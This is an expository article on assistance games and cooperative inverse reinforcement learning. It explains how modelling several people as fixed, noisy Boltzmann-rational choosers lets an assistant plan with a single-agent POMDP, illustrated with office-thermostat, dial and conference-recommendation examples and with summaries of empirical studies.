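# Treating several humans as non-strategic noisy choosers so that an assistant can plan with a POMDP

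## Assistants that must learn what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system, the assistant, that acts for one or more people, the principals, without knowing at the start what they want. The assistant learns by observing what the principals do. With a single principal, both parties have the same goal, and the model reduces to a well-studied kind of planning problem. When several principals disagree, each may have reason to act in ways that bias the assistant's conclusions in her own favor, and planning becomes a game among people. A common shortcut ignores this possibility and treats each principal as a somewhat random chooser whose habits stay the same whatever the assistant does.

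Suppose an assistant sets the temperature of an office shared by Ana, who is most comfortable at 20 °C, and Ben, who is most comfortable at 24 °C. Neither has told the assistant their preference, and it observes only when each presses "warmer" or "cooler" on their own panel. *Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) presents a design for a controller that picks one temperature for several users. Each user has a band of acceptable temperatures, and if all the bands overlap, the best range is the overlap. If Ana's and Ben's bands do not overlap, somebody will be uncomfortable, and each can use the buttons to pull the temperature toward their own band. Occupants can notice what their inputs achieve. *smartSDH* (2020) describes a building where people spent points over five months to change the shared lighting, and an auction-like rule turned their bids into one setting. One player first signalled dislike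 of both the dimmest and the medium light, and got the dimmest. After seeing that compromise led to a brighter room overall, the same player became more willing to accept medium light.

### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward is a number that measures how good a single step is for somebody. Ana's reward might be minus the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C, which is 0 at 20 °C, −4 at 22 °C and −16 at 24 °C. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent in a world that it sees completely. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

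In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state and receives observations that are only statistically related to it. The agent's policy maps the history of those observations to an action. The agent can replace the history with a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it cannot see. Suppose Ana is alone in the office and the assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer 20 or 24 degrees. With the room at 22, a person who prefers 24 presses "warmer" four times in five, and a person who prefers 20 does so one time in five. After Ana presses "warmer" once, the probability that she prefers 24 is 0.8. After a second press, with the room still at 22, it is 0.94.

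That calculation requires a rule linking what a person wants to what she does. The usual rule is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). A higher rationality parameter β means less noise. If the correct button is worth 1 to Ana and the wrong one 0, she picks the correct one half the time at β = 0, 80% of the time at β = 1.39 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

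The formula does not specify what "value" includes. A myopic person counts only the immediate reward of a choice, while a strategic person also counts what the assistant will infer from it and do in response. Because noise is separate from foresight, a Boltzmann-rational person may be either myopic or strategic.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates the difference with a cooking task. A robot must help a human prepare either a sandwich or tomato soup without knowing which she wants. If she chooses ingredients based only on her recipe and what is already on the counter, she is part of the robot's environment, and the robot faces a POMDP. If she also considers how the robot will respond, she is a second player.

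### The game with one human

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the one-human assistance game its standard form. The name, often shortened to CIRL, refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. The game has these parts:

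- a set S of world states, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both parties' actions;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, which the paper calls the robot;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where θ encodes what the human wants (in the office, her ideal temperature);
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ) that depends on the state s, the human's action h, the assistant's action a and θ;
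- a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

θ is drawn at random at the start, and only the human sees it. At every step, the human and the assistant both see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

Because the human and the assistant share the same reward, the human gains when the assistant learns what she wants, and she may accept a lower immediate reward to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the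 robot would infer a stronger preference and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better overall by making one of each, which loses 0.02 at first but leads the robot to make 50 of each.

Comparing totals gives the exact range. One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ). The balanced choice is therefore worth more when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). A myopic human would make it only when θ is exactly 0.5. This kind of helpful strategic behaviour is called pedagogic. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrators who approximated pedagogic behaviour did better than myopic ones on every measure that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used.

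For years researchers solved these games only in toy worlds. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. When paired with a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158 and built 27% of the goal itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. The assistant trained with a fixed model of the human, so this large-scale success already depends on treating the person as part of the environment.

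### Why one planner can stand in for two

Planning for two agents with private information is in general far harder than planning for one, even when they share a reward. The general problem is called a decentralized POMDP, and in it each agent must act on its own observations alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first version 2000) that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents over a finite horizon. NEXP is the class of problems that a machine able to guess solutions could solve in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving them exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time. A POMDP with one agent is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard, but known exact methods solve it in exponential time.

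A belief about the world is no longer enough. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that each agent must also predict the other, whose actions depend on observations the first agent never saw. His smallest example has two rescuers, each with a private signal that points to the right one of two doors 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals and sent both rescuers to the same door would average 6. If entering different doors scores −20, the best the rescuers can do without sharing their signals is to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an average of 0.

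Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to apply single-agent methods to problems with several controllers. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share. She gives each controller a rule for choosing an action based on its private information, since she can't see that information and so can't choose the action herself. In their toy example, two controllers share one binary observation, and each has one private binary observation and chooses between two actions. A direct search has to compare 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator treats the two values of the shared observation separately and compares 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in total.

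The one-human assistance game suits this device unusually well because the shared reward gives the coordinator a single quantity to maximise and θ is the only private information. In the office with Ana alone, the coordinator might issue the rule "press cooler if your ideal is 20, warmer if it is 24", together with an action for the assistant. Ana applies the rule to her true θ, and the coordinator sees which button she presses and updates the belief about θ. The two-player game thus becomes a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduction works for every CIRL game and that the POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| states. In a general decentralized problem, the hidden state would also include each party's history of observations, which would make the state space exponentially larger. It follows from their result that some optimal pair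 of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

If Ana has three actions (two buttons and doing nothing) and ten possible ideal temperatures, and the assistant has five settings, the coordinator still has 3^10 × 5 = 295,245 options at every step. Malik and colleagues reduced these to the assistant's five settings. Because the human knows θ and sees the state, a planner can compute her best reply to any given plan of the assistant and discard her other rules. Their method also handles a Boltzmann-rational human, provided that her values take the assistant's future behaviour into account, so their noisy human is still strategic.

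The reduction finds the best pair of policies, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, nobody can program the human to follow hers. Because the reward is shared, the optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by departing from it alone, but the two may still fail to reach it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference can change from round to round and each side learns separately. Its efficient algorithms achieve, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

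### Principals who disagree

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines the game that results when Ben is back in the office. Each of N humans has a private reward function, R₁, …, R_N, and a social welfare function W combines these into one objective for the assistant. W is usually the sum of the rewards, but it can instead be the smallest of them, which protects whoever is worst off. If a third colleague shares Ana's taste, so that the ideal temperatures are 20, 20 and 24 °C, the sum of the squared-distance rewards is highest at 21.3 °C, while the smallest reward is highest at 22 °C.

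Even after W is chosen, the assistant maximises W(R₁, …, R_N) while human i maximises only R_i. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, with distinct rewards "there is no best joint policy, only equilibria". In the one-human game, the optimal policies were also an equilibrium, so following them was in the human's own interest. This is no longer guaranteed when the humans' rewards conflict. A coordinator could still compute the policies that maximise W, but Ana might do better by breaking the rule it gives her.

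In a variant of the office example, Ana and Ben have dials marked from 10 to 30 instead of buttons, and each uses a dial to indicate an ideal temperature. The assistant takes the readings at face value and maximises the sum of the rewards, which means setting the room to the average reading. Honest readings of 20 and 24 give 22 °C, and each person's reward is −4. If Ana exaggerates by turning her dial to 16, the room goes to 20. Her reward rises to 0, Ben's falls to −16, and the total drops from −8 to −16. Ben can exaggerate in turn. The only settings from which neither would move are 10 for Ana and 30 for Ben, which put the room at 20. With dials marked from 12 to 32, the room would end up at 22, so the outcome depends on where the scale ends. An assistant that expected exaggeration could discount the readings, but the right discount depends on how much people exaggerate, which in turn depends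 on the discount.

In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) say the natural way to steer a system that learns from demonstrations is to exaggerate, acting as if one likes or dislikes something more than one does. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters got it to mix racist comments into its posts, partly by sending it extreme messages.

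Control theorists have tried to adapt the coordinator to parties with different aims. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) gives each party a "virtual player", who sees the common information and issues rules to that party alone. The virtual players all have the same information, which simplifies the problem, but they still play a game against each other. Solving that game backwards from the last step also requires that beliefs about private information do not depend on the strategies people have used. An assistance game violates that condition, because what a press of "warmer" reveals about Ana depends on her policy for pressing it.

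In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested, as an interesting extension, an assistant that maximises the collective utility of humans whose objectives may compete. They called this "akin to mechanism design", the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people still produce a good collective result. The first of the two 2020 papers took up that suggestion and also analysed a simpler setting in which nobody is strategic. In that setting, each human chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × her immediate reward), which makes her both Boltzmann-rational and myopic. Ana's presses then depend only on her own tastes and the temperature of the room, so she is again part of the assistant's environment, like the cook who pays no attention to the robot.

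## How a fixed model of each human makes the problem a POMDP again

To treat Ana and Ben as part of the assistant's environment, we need only assume that each follows a choice rule that a designer can write down before choosing the assistant's policy. Person i's rule, π_i(h_i | s, θ_i), gives the probability that they take action h_i when the visible state is s and their reward parameter is θ_i. The rules may differ between people, but none depends on the assistant's policy or on anyone else's reward parameter.

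The myopic Boltzmann rule from Fickinger and colleagues is one example, with k running over all the actions open to her:

π_i(h_i | s, θ_i) = exp(β R_i(s, h_i; θ_i)) / Σ_k exp(β R_i(s, k; θ_i))

If a human's reward also depends on what the assistant does in the same step, she needs a guess about the assistant's action. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) gives its myopic human some probability distribution over the assistant's actions. To get a POMDP, the designer has to fix that distribution along with the rest of the human's decision rule, because the rule would no longer be fixed if the distribution tracked the assistant's real policy.

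### The parts of the POMDP

With the rules in place, the assistant is the only decision-maker left. Its problem has these parts:

- the state (s, θ_1, …, θ_N), of which the assistant sees s but none of the reward parameters, which never change;
- the assistant's own actions a, and nobody else's;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, θ, a) = Σ_h T(s′ | s, h, a) × Π_i π_i(h_i | s, θ_i), where T describes the physical world, h is a combination of everybody's actions and the sum runs over all such combinations;
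- observations, which are the new state s′ and the actions h that people took;
- the reward W(R_1, …, R_N), averaged over h in the same way;
- the starting distribution and discount factor of the original game.

The transition formula averages over the humans' possible actions. Suppose each press of "warmer" or "cooler" moves the office by half a degree, and each person independently presses the right button four times in five. If Ana prefers 20 °C and Ben 24 °C, a room at 22 °C warms by a degree with probability 0.16, cools by a degree with probability 0.16 and otherwise stays the same. If both prefer 24 °C, it warms with probability 0.64 and cools with probability 0.04. The assistant can therefore treat both people as part of a random environment whose transition probabilities depend on their hidden preferences.

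A POMDP adds up rewards over time, so W applies to each step separately rather than to each person's total. The two approaches give the same result when W is the sum of the humans' rewards, but they can differ when W is the smallest reward. For example, an assistant that suits Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday treats them equally over the two days, but both days get a low reward because somebody is uncomfortable on each.

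The construction is older than the assistance game. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats a user's utility function as the hidden state for a system that asks her questions and then makes a decision for her. The probability of each answer, given her true utilities, has the same role as a physical sensor's error rate. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) also lets the human act in the world. In its "hidden-goal MDP", a person chooses one goal from a finite set and then takes turns with the assistant. Her policy depends on the current state and her goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". The paper describes the problem as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, where the assistant has to work out which one it is in.

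Laidlaw and colleagues call the one-human version an assistance POMDP and credit the general equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. Much of inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure, since many of its algorithms, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, amount to estimating the hidden state for a best response to some fixed human policy. They also point out that this construction leaves out any incentive for the human to teach, because it treats the human as part of the environment.

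### One belief per person

After each step the assistant multiplies the old probability of every combination of reward parameters by the probability that people with those parameters would have done what they did:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × Π_i π_i(h_i | s, θ_i)

Once the assistant has seen everybody's actions, the new state s′ adds no evidence about their preferences, because the physics of the room does not depend on those preferences. The assistant's action drops out of the formula for the same reason. The assistant can still affect what it learns by moving the room to a temperature at which button presses are informative. People who prefer 20 °C and people who prefer 24 °C tend to press different buttons at 22 °C, but nearly all of them press "cooler" at 28 °C.

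Now suppose the assistant's starting beliefs about different people are independent, so that b(θ) = b_1(θ_1) × … × b_N(θ_N). The probability of the observed actions is also a product with one factor per person. The updated belief is therefore a product again, and each factor has its own update:

b_i′(θ_i) ∝ b_i(θ_i) × π_i(h_i | s, θ_i)

The same argument applies at every later step, so the belief remains a product. For ten people with five possible rewards each, the assistant stores 10 × 5 = 50 numbers instead of the 5^10 = 9,765,625 needed for a table of all combinations. When W is the sum and each person cares only about the temperature, the assistant can also compute the expected welfare of a given temperature one person at a time.

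The split depends on the assistant knowing who did what. Suppose Ana and Ben share one panel, each is equally likely to prefer 20 or 24, and the assistant sees a single press of "warmer" that is equally likely to have come from either. The probability that both prefer 24 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Each person's own probability of preferring 24 rises to 0.65, but 0.65 × 0.65 is 0.42, so multiplying the individual probabilities no longer gives the joint probability. This is because the more the assistant believes that Ana prefers 24, the weaker the press is as evidence that Ben does.

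The assumption that priors are independent can also be wrong. If Ana and Ben both sit by a draughty window, evidence that one of them wants more heat is evidence about the other. The assistant can handle this by keeping one set of tables for the case where the window leaks and another for the case where it doesn't, plus a probability for each case. For ten people, this still takes only about a hundred numbers.

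*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) derives the same split for games between strategic players, provided that their private types are independent and everyone sees the actions. The saving therefore does not come from the fixed rules. Their advantage is that the assistant has the likelihoods from the start, whereas in a game between strategic players the update for each player uses her equilibrium strategy, which nobody knows until they have solved the game.

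### Two dials

The office with dials instead of buttons is small enough to solve by hand. Person i's ideal temperature is t_i, which replaces θ_i, and she loses (x − t_i)² when the room is at x. She turns her dial once, to d_i, and the assistant then sets x to minimise the total loss. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the assistant starts with a flat prior, under which all ideal temperatures are equally likely, and we ignore the ends of the dial.

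A myopic person treats her reading as if it were the temperature she will get. She values a reading d_i at −(d_i − t_i)², where t_i is her true ideal, so the Boltzmann rule makes its probability density proportional to exp(−β(d_i − t_i)²). A Gaussian with mean t_i and variance σ² has density proportional to exp(−(d_i − t_i)² / (2σ²)), so her readings follow a Gaussian with mean t_i and variance 1/(2β). The standard deviation is 1 °C at β = 0.5 and 0.5 °C at β = 2.

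With a flat prior, Bayes' rule simply turns this around. Having seen d_i, the assistant's belief about t_i is a Gaussian centred on d_i with the same variance. The expected total loss at temperature x is

Σ_i [(x − d_i)² + 1/(2β)]

and it is smallest when x is the mean of the readings. The 1/(2β) terms are the assistant's remaining uncertainty about each person, which no setting can remove. Exact readings of 24 and 20 again give 22 °C and a total loss of 8. Readings usually miss by a little, and at β = 0.5 the expected total loss is 9.

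Taking the dials at face value is therefore exactly optimal if people follow the assumed rule, even though it is also the policy that rewards exaggeration. When people demonstrate first and the assistant then acts without further feedback, as here, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary planning problem. Fickinger and colleagues proved that the assistant can then average the welfare function over its belief and plan to maximize that average.

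β has dropped out of the decision, so the assistant need not know how noisy anyone is, or even whether Ana is noisier than Ben. That is a special feature of the flat prior. If the assistant started out expecting ideals near 22 °C, it would pull each estimate toward 22, and it would pull harder for a noisier person. The ends of a real dial would also matter, since somebody whose ideal lies near the end of the scale can err in only one direction.

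If people gave several readings, the assistant would need to store only two numbers per person, the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Coarser evidence makes the belief harder to store. Boutilier considered yes-or-no questions that compare a utility with a threshold. Each answer splits a Gaussian belief at the threshold into two truncated pieces with new weights, so the number of pieces doubles with every answer. Ten answers turn one Gaussian into 1,024 pieces, and the system eventually has to replace them with a simpler approximation.

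### How much smaller the problem becomes

The coordinator for one human has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options at every step, where A_H and A_R are the sets of human and assistant actions. With 4 human actions, 5 possible rewards and 4 assistant actions, it has 4^5 × 4 = 4,096 options. A coordinator that gave a rule to each of two people would have over four million. If each person's rule is fixed, the assistant chooses among only its own 4 actions, however many people there are.

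The size of the action set greatly affects how much time and memory planning takes. Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration, a method that works backwards from the last step, on their cooking task with two ingredients. On the coordinator POMDP, it took 395 seconds with three possible recipes and ran out of the computer's 16 GB of memory with four. Their modified version took 0.11 seconds with three recipes and 0.16 seconds with four.

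That version also considers only the assistant's actions, although its human still responds to the assistant's plan. So for a single human, a designer can use the small action set without giving up foresight. The method does not work for several people who disagree, because it relies on a human who knows everything that the assistant does not, and on values that the human and the assistant share. Ana does not know Ben's reward parameter, and the planner's stored values measure social welfare, which is not what Ana maximises. A planner could store separate values for each person, but Ana's and Ben's best replies would then depend on each other.

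Even with fixed rules, the number of possible observations grows exponentially with the number of people. Ten people with four actions each can produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations of actions in a single step. Each combination is a possible observation, and an exact planner must plan what to do after each one.

The problem also remains computationally hard. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether a hidden-goal MDP has a policy of a given value over a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if the world is deterministic. Determinism reduces the difficulty to NP-complete for general POMDPs, but not here, because the human's choices are still random. The proof uses a human whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until the episode ends, and Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological".

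They also studied a milder class in which the person accepts an offer of help if it suits her goal, which earns a bonus, and otherwise ignores it without penalty. In this class, a policy that looks only one step ahead loses little compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which never exceeds the logarithm of the number of goals. One-step planning is less safe when gathering information carries a penalty. Boutilier notes that such a planner will never ask a question if no single answer could change its decision, even when several answers together would be worth having.

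Researchers therefore solve most of these problems approximately. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study an assistant that can either act or give up some reward to question one of several teachers, who differ in β. Fixing how the teachers answer turns an intractable game into a POMDP whose transition probabilities stay the same when the planner revises its plan. A tree-search program simulates possible futures from samples of the hidden state. The teachers all share one utility function, so the example does not cover conflict between humans.

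Approximate methods differ widely in how well they work. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant did not reduce the number of actions the simulated human needed. Most early attempts to place or break a block were wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. In the successful version, a neural network learned to predict both the human's actions and the rewards, and the assistant used those predictions to search through possible plans.

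### Noise and foresight

The reduction to a POMDP requires only that each human's rule for choosing stay the same when the assistant's policy changes. The rule doesn't have to be noisy. Ana could press the correct button every time and the problem would still be a POMDP. Modeling noise helps with inference, because without it one mistaken press would make the assistant assign zero probability to the truth.

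Modeling a human as noisy does not by itself make the model fixed. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the best long-run result that the team can expect after that action. Q therefore depends on what the robot will do later, which depends on the belief it forms by interpreting her actions. To interpret them, the robot needs her choice rule, which contains Q. The belief update thus depends on the values that the planner is trying to compute.

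With one human and a shared reward, Fisac and colleagues can still solve the problem. They work backwards, looking at each step for a human rule and a robot interpretation that fit together. More than one pair may fit. For example, if a human can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, a convention can work whether each button requests the object of the same colour or the object of the other colour.

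In a kitchen example, a human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. A robot that assumes she ignores its beliefs learns too little from the wait and fails to make the soup. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) write in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that belief transitions depend on the whole human policy as well as on the observed action. Here, what her waiting means depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

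The dial example shows the same result more simply. If Ben took the averaging into account and Ana's dial stood at 20, the Boltzmann formula would centre his readings on 28 instead of 24. A different rule for combining the dials would move the centre again.

Myopia removes the circularity because the immediate reward of an action contains no term for the assistant's future behaviour. A far-sighted human can also have a fixed decision rule. Lazarski and Fisac describe a "solipsistic" human who plans many steps ahead as though she were working alone. She is Boltzmann-rational, and her values come from an ordinary single-person MDP that a designer can solve before considering the assistant.

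*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) separates the two properties in the same way. Its "literal" human chooses noisily according to each action's best long-run value for her own task in a small grid world. Its "pedagogic" human also chooses noisily, but for a modified reward that also counts how well her actions teach a robot. One parameter sets the weight she puts on teaching, and another sets her noise. Even the pedagogic human would have a fixed rule if she had in mind an imaginary robot that stayed the same whatever the designer built.

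### Which responses fit into the state

People react to the systems around them, and a fixed rule allows some of these reactions. We can test whether it allows Ana's by imagining that the assistant's policy is replaced with another that would have led to exactly the same events in the office so far. If the probabilities of her next action stay the same, her reaction fits into a POMDP.

Reactions to what the assistant has already done pass this test. If Ben presses "warmer" more insistently after several cold days, the designer can add a count of recent cold days to the state, and Ben's rule is fixed again. The same goes for people who are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models such people as choosing repeatedly among options and learning from the results. In its simulations, a robot that took this learning into account improved the results of most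 types of learner, while a robot that assumed a settled, noisily optimal human could leave people worse off than no robot.

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski describe both the human and the AI with Bayesian best-response models. The AI's task of helping a human of limited rationality still reduces to a POMDP, specifically a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, whose hidden state also includes unknown features of the model itself. The reduction therefore still holds when a person forms expectations about the assistant from experience and acts on them, as long as those expectations depend only on past events.

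A fixed model of each human makes the problem a POMDP again, but with a larger hidden state. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models the human as having a cognitive state that changes with what she observes and the help she receives. The assistant has to maintain a belief about both this state and her cognitive limits. Because the cognitive state may be a sequence that grows over time, the space of possible beliefs becomes very large, and standard planning methods often work poorly.

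Reactions to how the assistant will interpret an action fail the test. Suppose one policy averages the dials and another ignores any reading above 26. If every reading so far has been below 26, the two policies have behaved identically, but Ben's next reading may differ if he knows which one is running. No extra entry in the state can capture this, because Ben is responding to a policy that the planner has yet to choose. Adding the assistant's current belief to the state doesn't help either, since the assistant needs Ben's rule to compute that belief.

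The humans may also react to one another. If Ana presses "cooler" because she saw Ben press "warmer" a minute ago, his press is a past event, so it can go into the state. Her rule then depends on his action but still not on his reward parameter, and the belief still splits into one table per person. If instead each predicts what the other is about to do, the two are playing a game with each other.

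Whether that game defeats the reduction depends on whether the assistant affects it. If Ana and Ben were competing for the desk by the window, and the assistant had no influence over desks, a designer could in principle solve their game once and insert the solution as a fixed joint rule. In an assistance game, they usually have no such contest independent of the assistant. Fickinger and colleagues observe that even when people give their demonstrations independently, their shared interest in what the robot will do creates a game between them. Ana cares about Ben's reading because the assistant will combine it with hers, so her reaction to him also depends on the assistant's policy.

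## The case for modelling people as noisy choosers

Researchers who fix everyone's choice rule in advance know they are leaving out reactions like Ana's. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", and say such a model is enough in many domains. The case for these models is practical, since planners can solve them, the resulting assistants have helped real people, and a wrong model of the person often does limited damage.

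The computational argument is strongest where people disagree, because the methods that model a single human as planning ahead, such as the learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, rely on the human and the assistant sharing a reward. However, most of the practical evidence comes from people who had the same goal as their assistant.

### Assistants that have helped people

In the fuller 2014 version of the hidden-goal model that Fern and colleagues first described in 2007, the designer need not know exactly how a person chooses actions. The assistant starts from a Boltzmann rule, under which she is more likely to choose actions that would better serve her goal if she were working alone. It treats this rule as a number of imaginary past actions and adds her real actions to them after each episode. If the starting rule counts as ten actions, eight through the left door and two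 through the right, and she then goes right ten times in a row, the estimated probability of going right rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The estimate improves over time, but the planner treats it as fixed whenever it chooses what to do.

Twelve computer science students tried the assistant in two games. In the first, a player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood or gold, and could enter a new square only through an open door. The assistant was not given her goal, but it could open one door before each of her turns. With its help, players needed 51% or 55% fewer actions, depending on the planning method, than the best possible solution without help. Opening doors at random would have cut the number of actions by 25%, and an assistant that was given the goal would have cut it by 78%. In the second game, players cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant cut the number of actions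 by 54% or 64%. It took less than 0.06 seconds to choose an action.

The assumption that players were oblivious to the assistant fitted some better than others. Some kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The assistant still saved about half of the actions when players took inefficient routes.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much harder version of the problem in Minecraft and found that it matters which fixed rule a designer picks. They compared eight models of a human builder. Two only pursued the reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann-rational choice. Three imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions, in half of which an experienced player helped. The last three used piKL, a method that searches for high-reward actions that stay close to what an imitation model predicts.

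The Boltzmann-like model predicted people badly. Its cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to what people did, was 12.2 when people built alone, compared with 2.0 for the piKL model trained on all the sessions. It also built far too fast. After five minutes, it had built 96% of a house on average, while people had built 42% and the piKL model 44%. The pure imitator with the lowest cross-entropy had built only 17%, probably because its small errors accumulated.

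Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant with the piKL model. In simulation, the assistant cut the human model's building actions from 245 to 179. In the user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in random order alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert himself. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

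This success supports using a human model that does not depend on the assistant's policy, but it does not support the simple Boltzmann formula, which was among the worst predictors. The piKL model also builds on an imitation model that uses the game's history, so its predictions can depend on what the assistant has already done. Each assistant served only one player, and the two were trying to build the same house.

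### Several teachers with one utility function

Freedman and colleagues extended the approach to several people. They started with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's comparisons of possible answers. Such systems usually treat all the comparisons as if one person had made them, even though annotators and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

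Their model, the hidden utility bandit, takes its name from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with uncertain payoffs. It has these parts:

- a set of items, each with a utility that the assistant cannot see;
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with its own fixed probabilities, also hidden;
- a set of teachers, each with a known β and a price per question;
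- a rule for selecting the two items that a teacher compares, which in the experiments was a random draw;
- a discount factor.

At each step, the assistant either pulls an arm or asks a teacher to compare two items. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but doesn't observe the utility. If it asks a teacher, a set amount is deducted from its reward and it sees which item the teacher picks. The teacher picks according to the Boltzmann rule, with that teacher's β.

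In the main example, an assistant recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Application papers are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference would be better. The assistant must therefore learn how much better one type is than another, as well as which is better. It can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The only drawback of asking is that the student gets no paper that day.

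Because the teachers' rule is fixed, the problem becomes an especially simple POMDP. The hidden state is the utility function together with the arms' item probabilities. The reward for pulling an arm is the average utility of its items, and the reward for asking a teacher is minus the price. The assistant observes either an item or a comparison, and the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each answer. No action changes the state, so an action matters only for its reward and the information it reveals. A good policy therefore asks a question only when the answer is worth the price. Freedman and colleagues credit this observation to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues that is the source of the general reduction.

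Freedman and colleagues' solution method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), uses a tree-search planner called POMCPOW. To keep the search manageable, ATS limits how many branches it explores and estimates the value of later steps with a simple default policy. Its choices converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations per decision grows. The researchers have no bound on its loss when the number of simulations is limited, so they rely on experiments.

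The experiments compared ATS with other methods on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. Some of the competing methods acted at random. Others spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps exploring, estimated the utilities once and then always recommended the conference that looked best. This schedule resembles ordinary reward learning, in which developers collect a batch of human feedback and then train on it. ATS and the fixed-schedule methods both found the best conference, recommending it about three times as often as a method that chose at random among all the actions. But ATS earned the most discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. It asked fewer questions early on and kept asking occasionally throughout the run.

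ATS also did much better when it could choose the teacher. With a randomly assigned teacher, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

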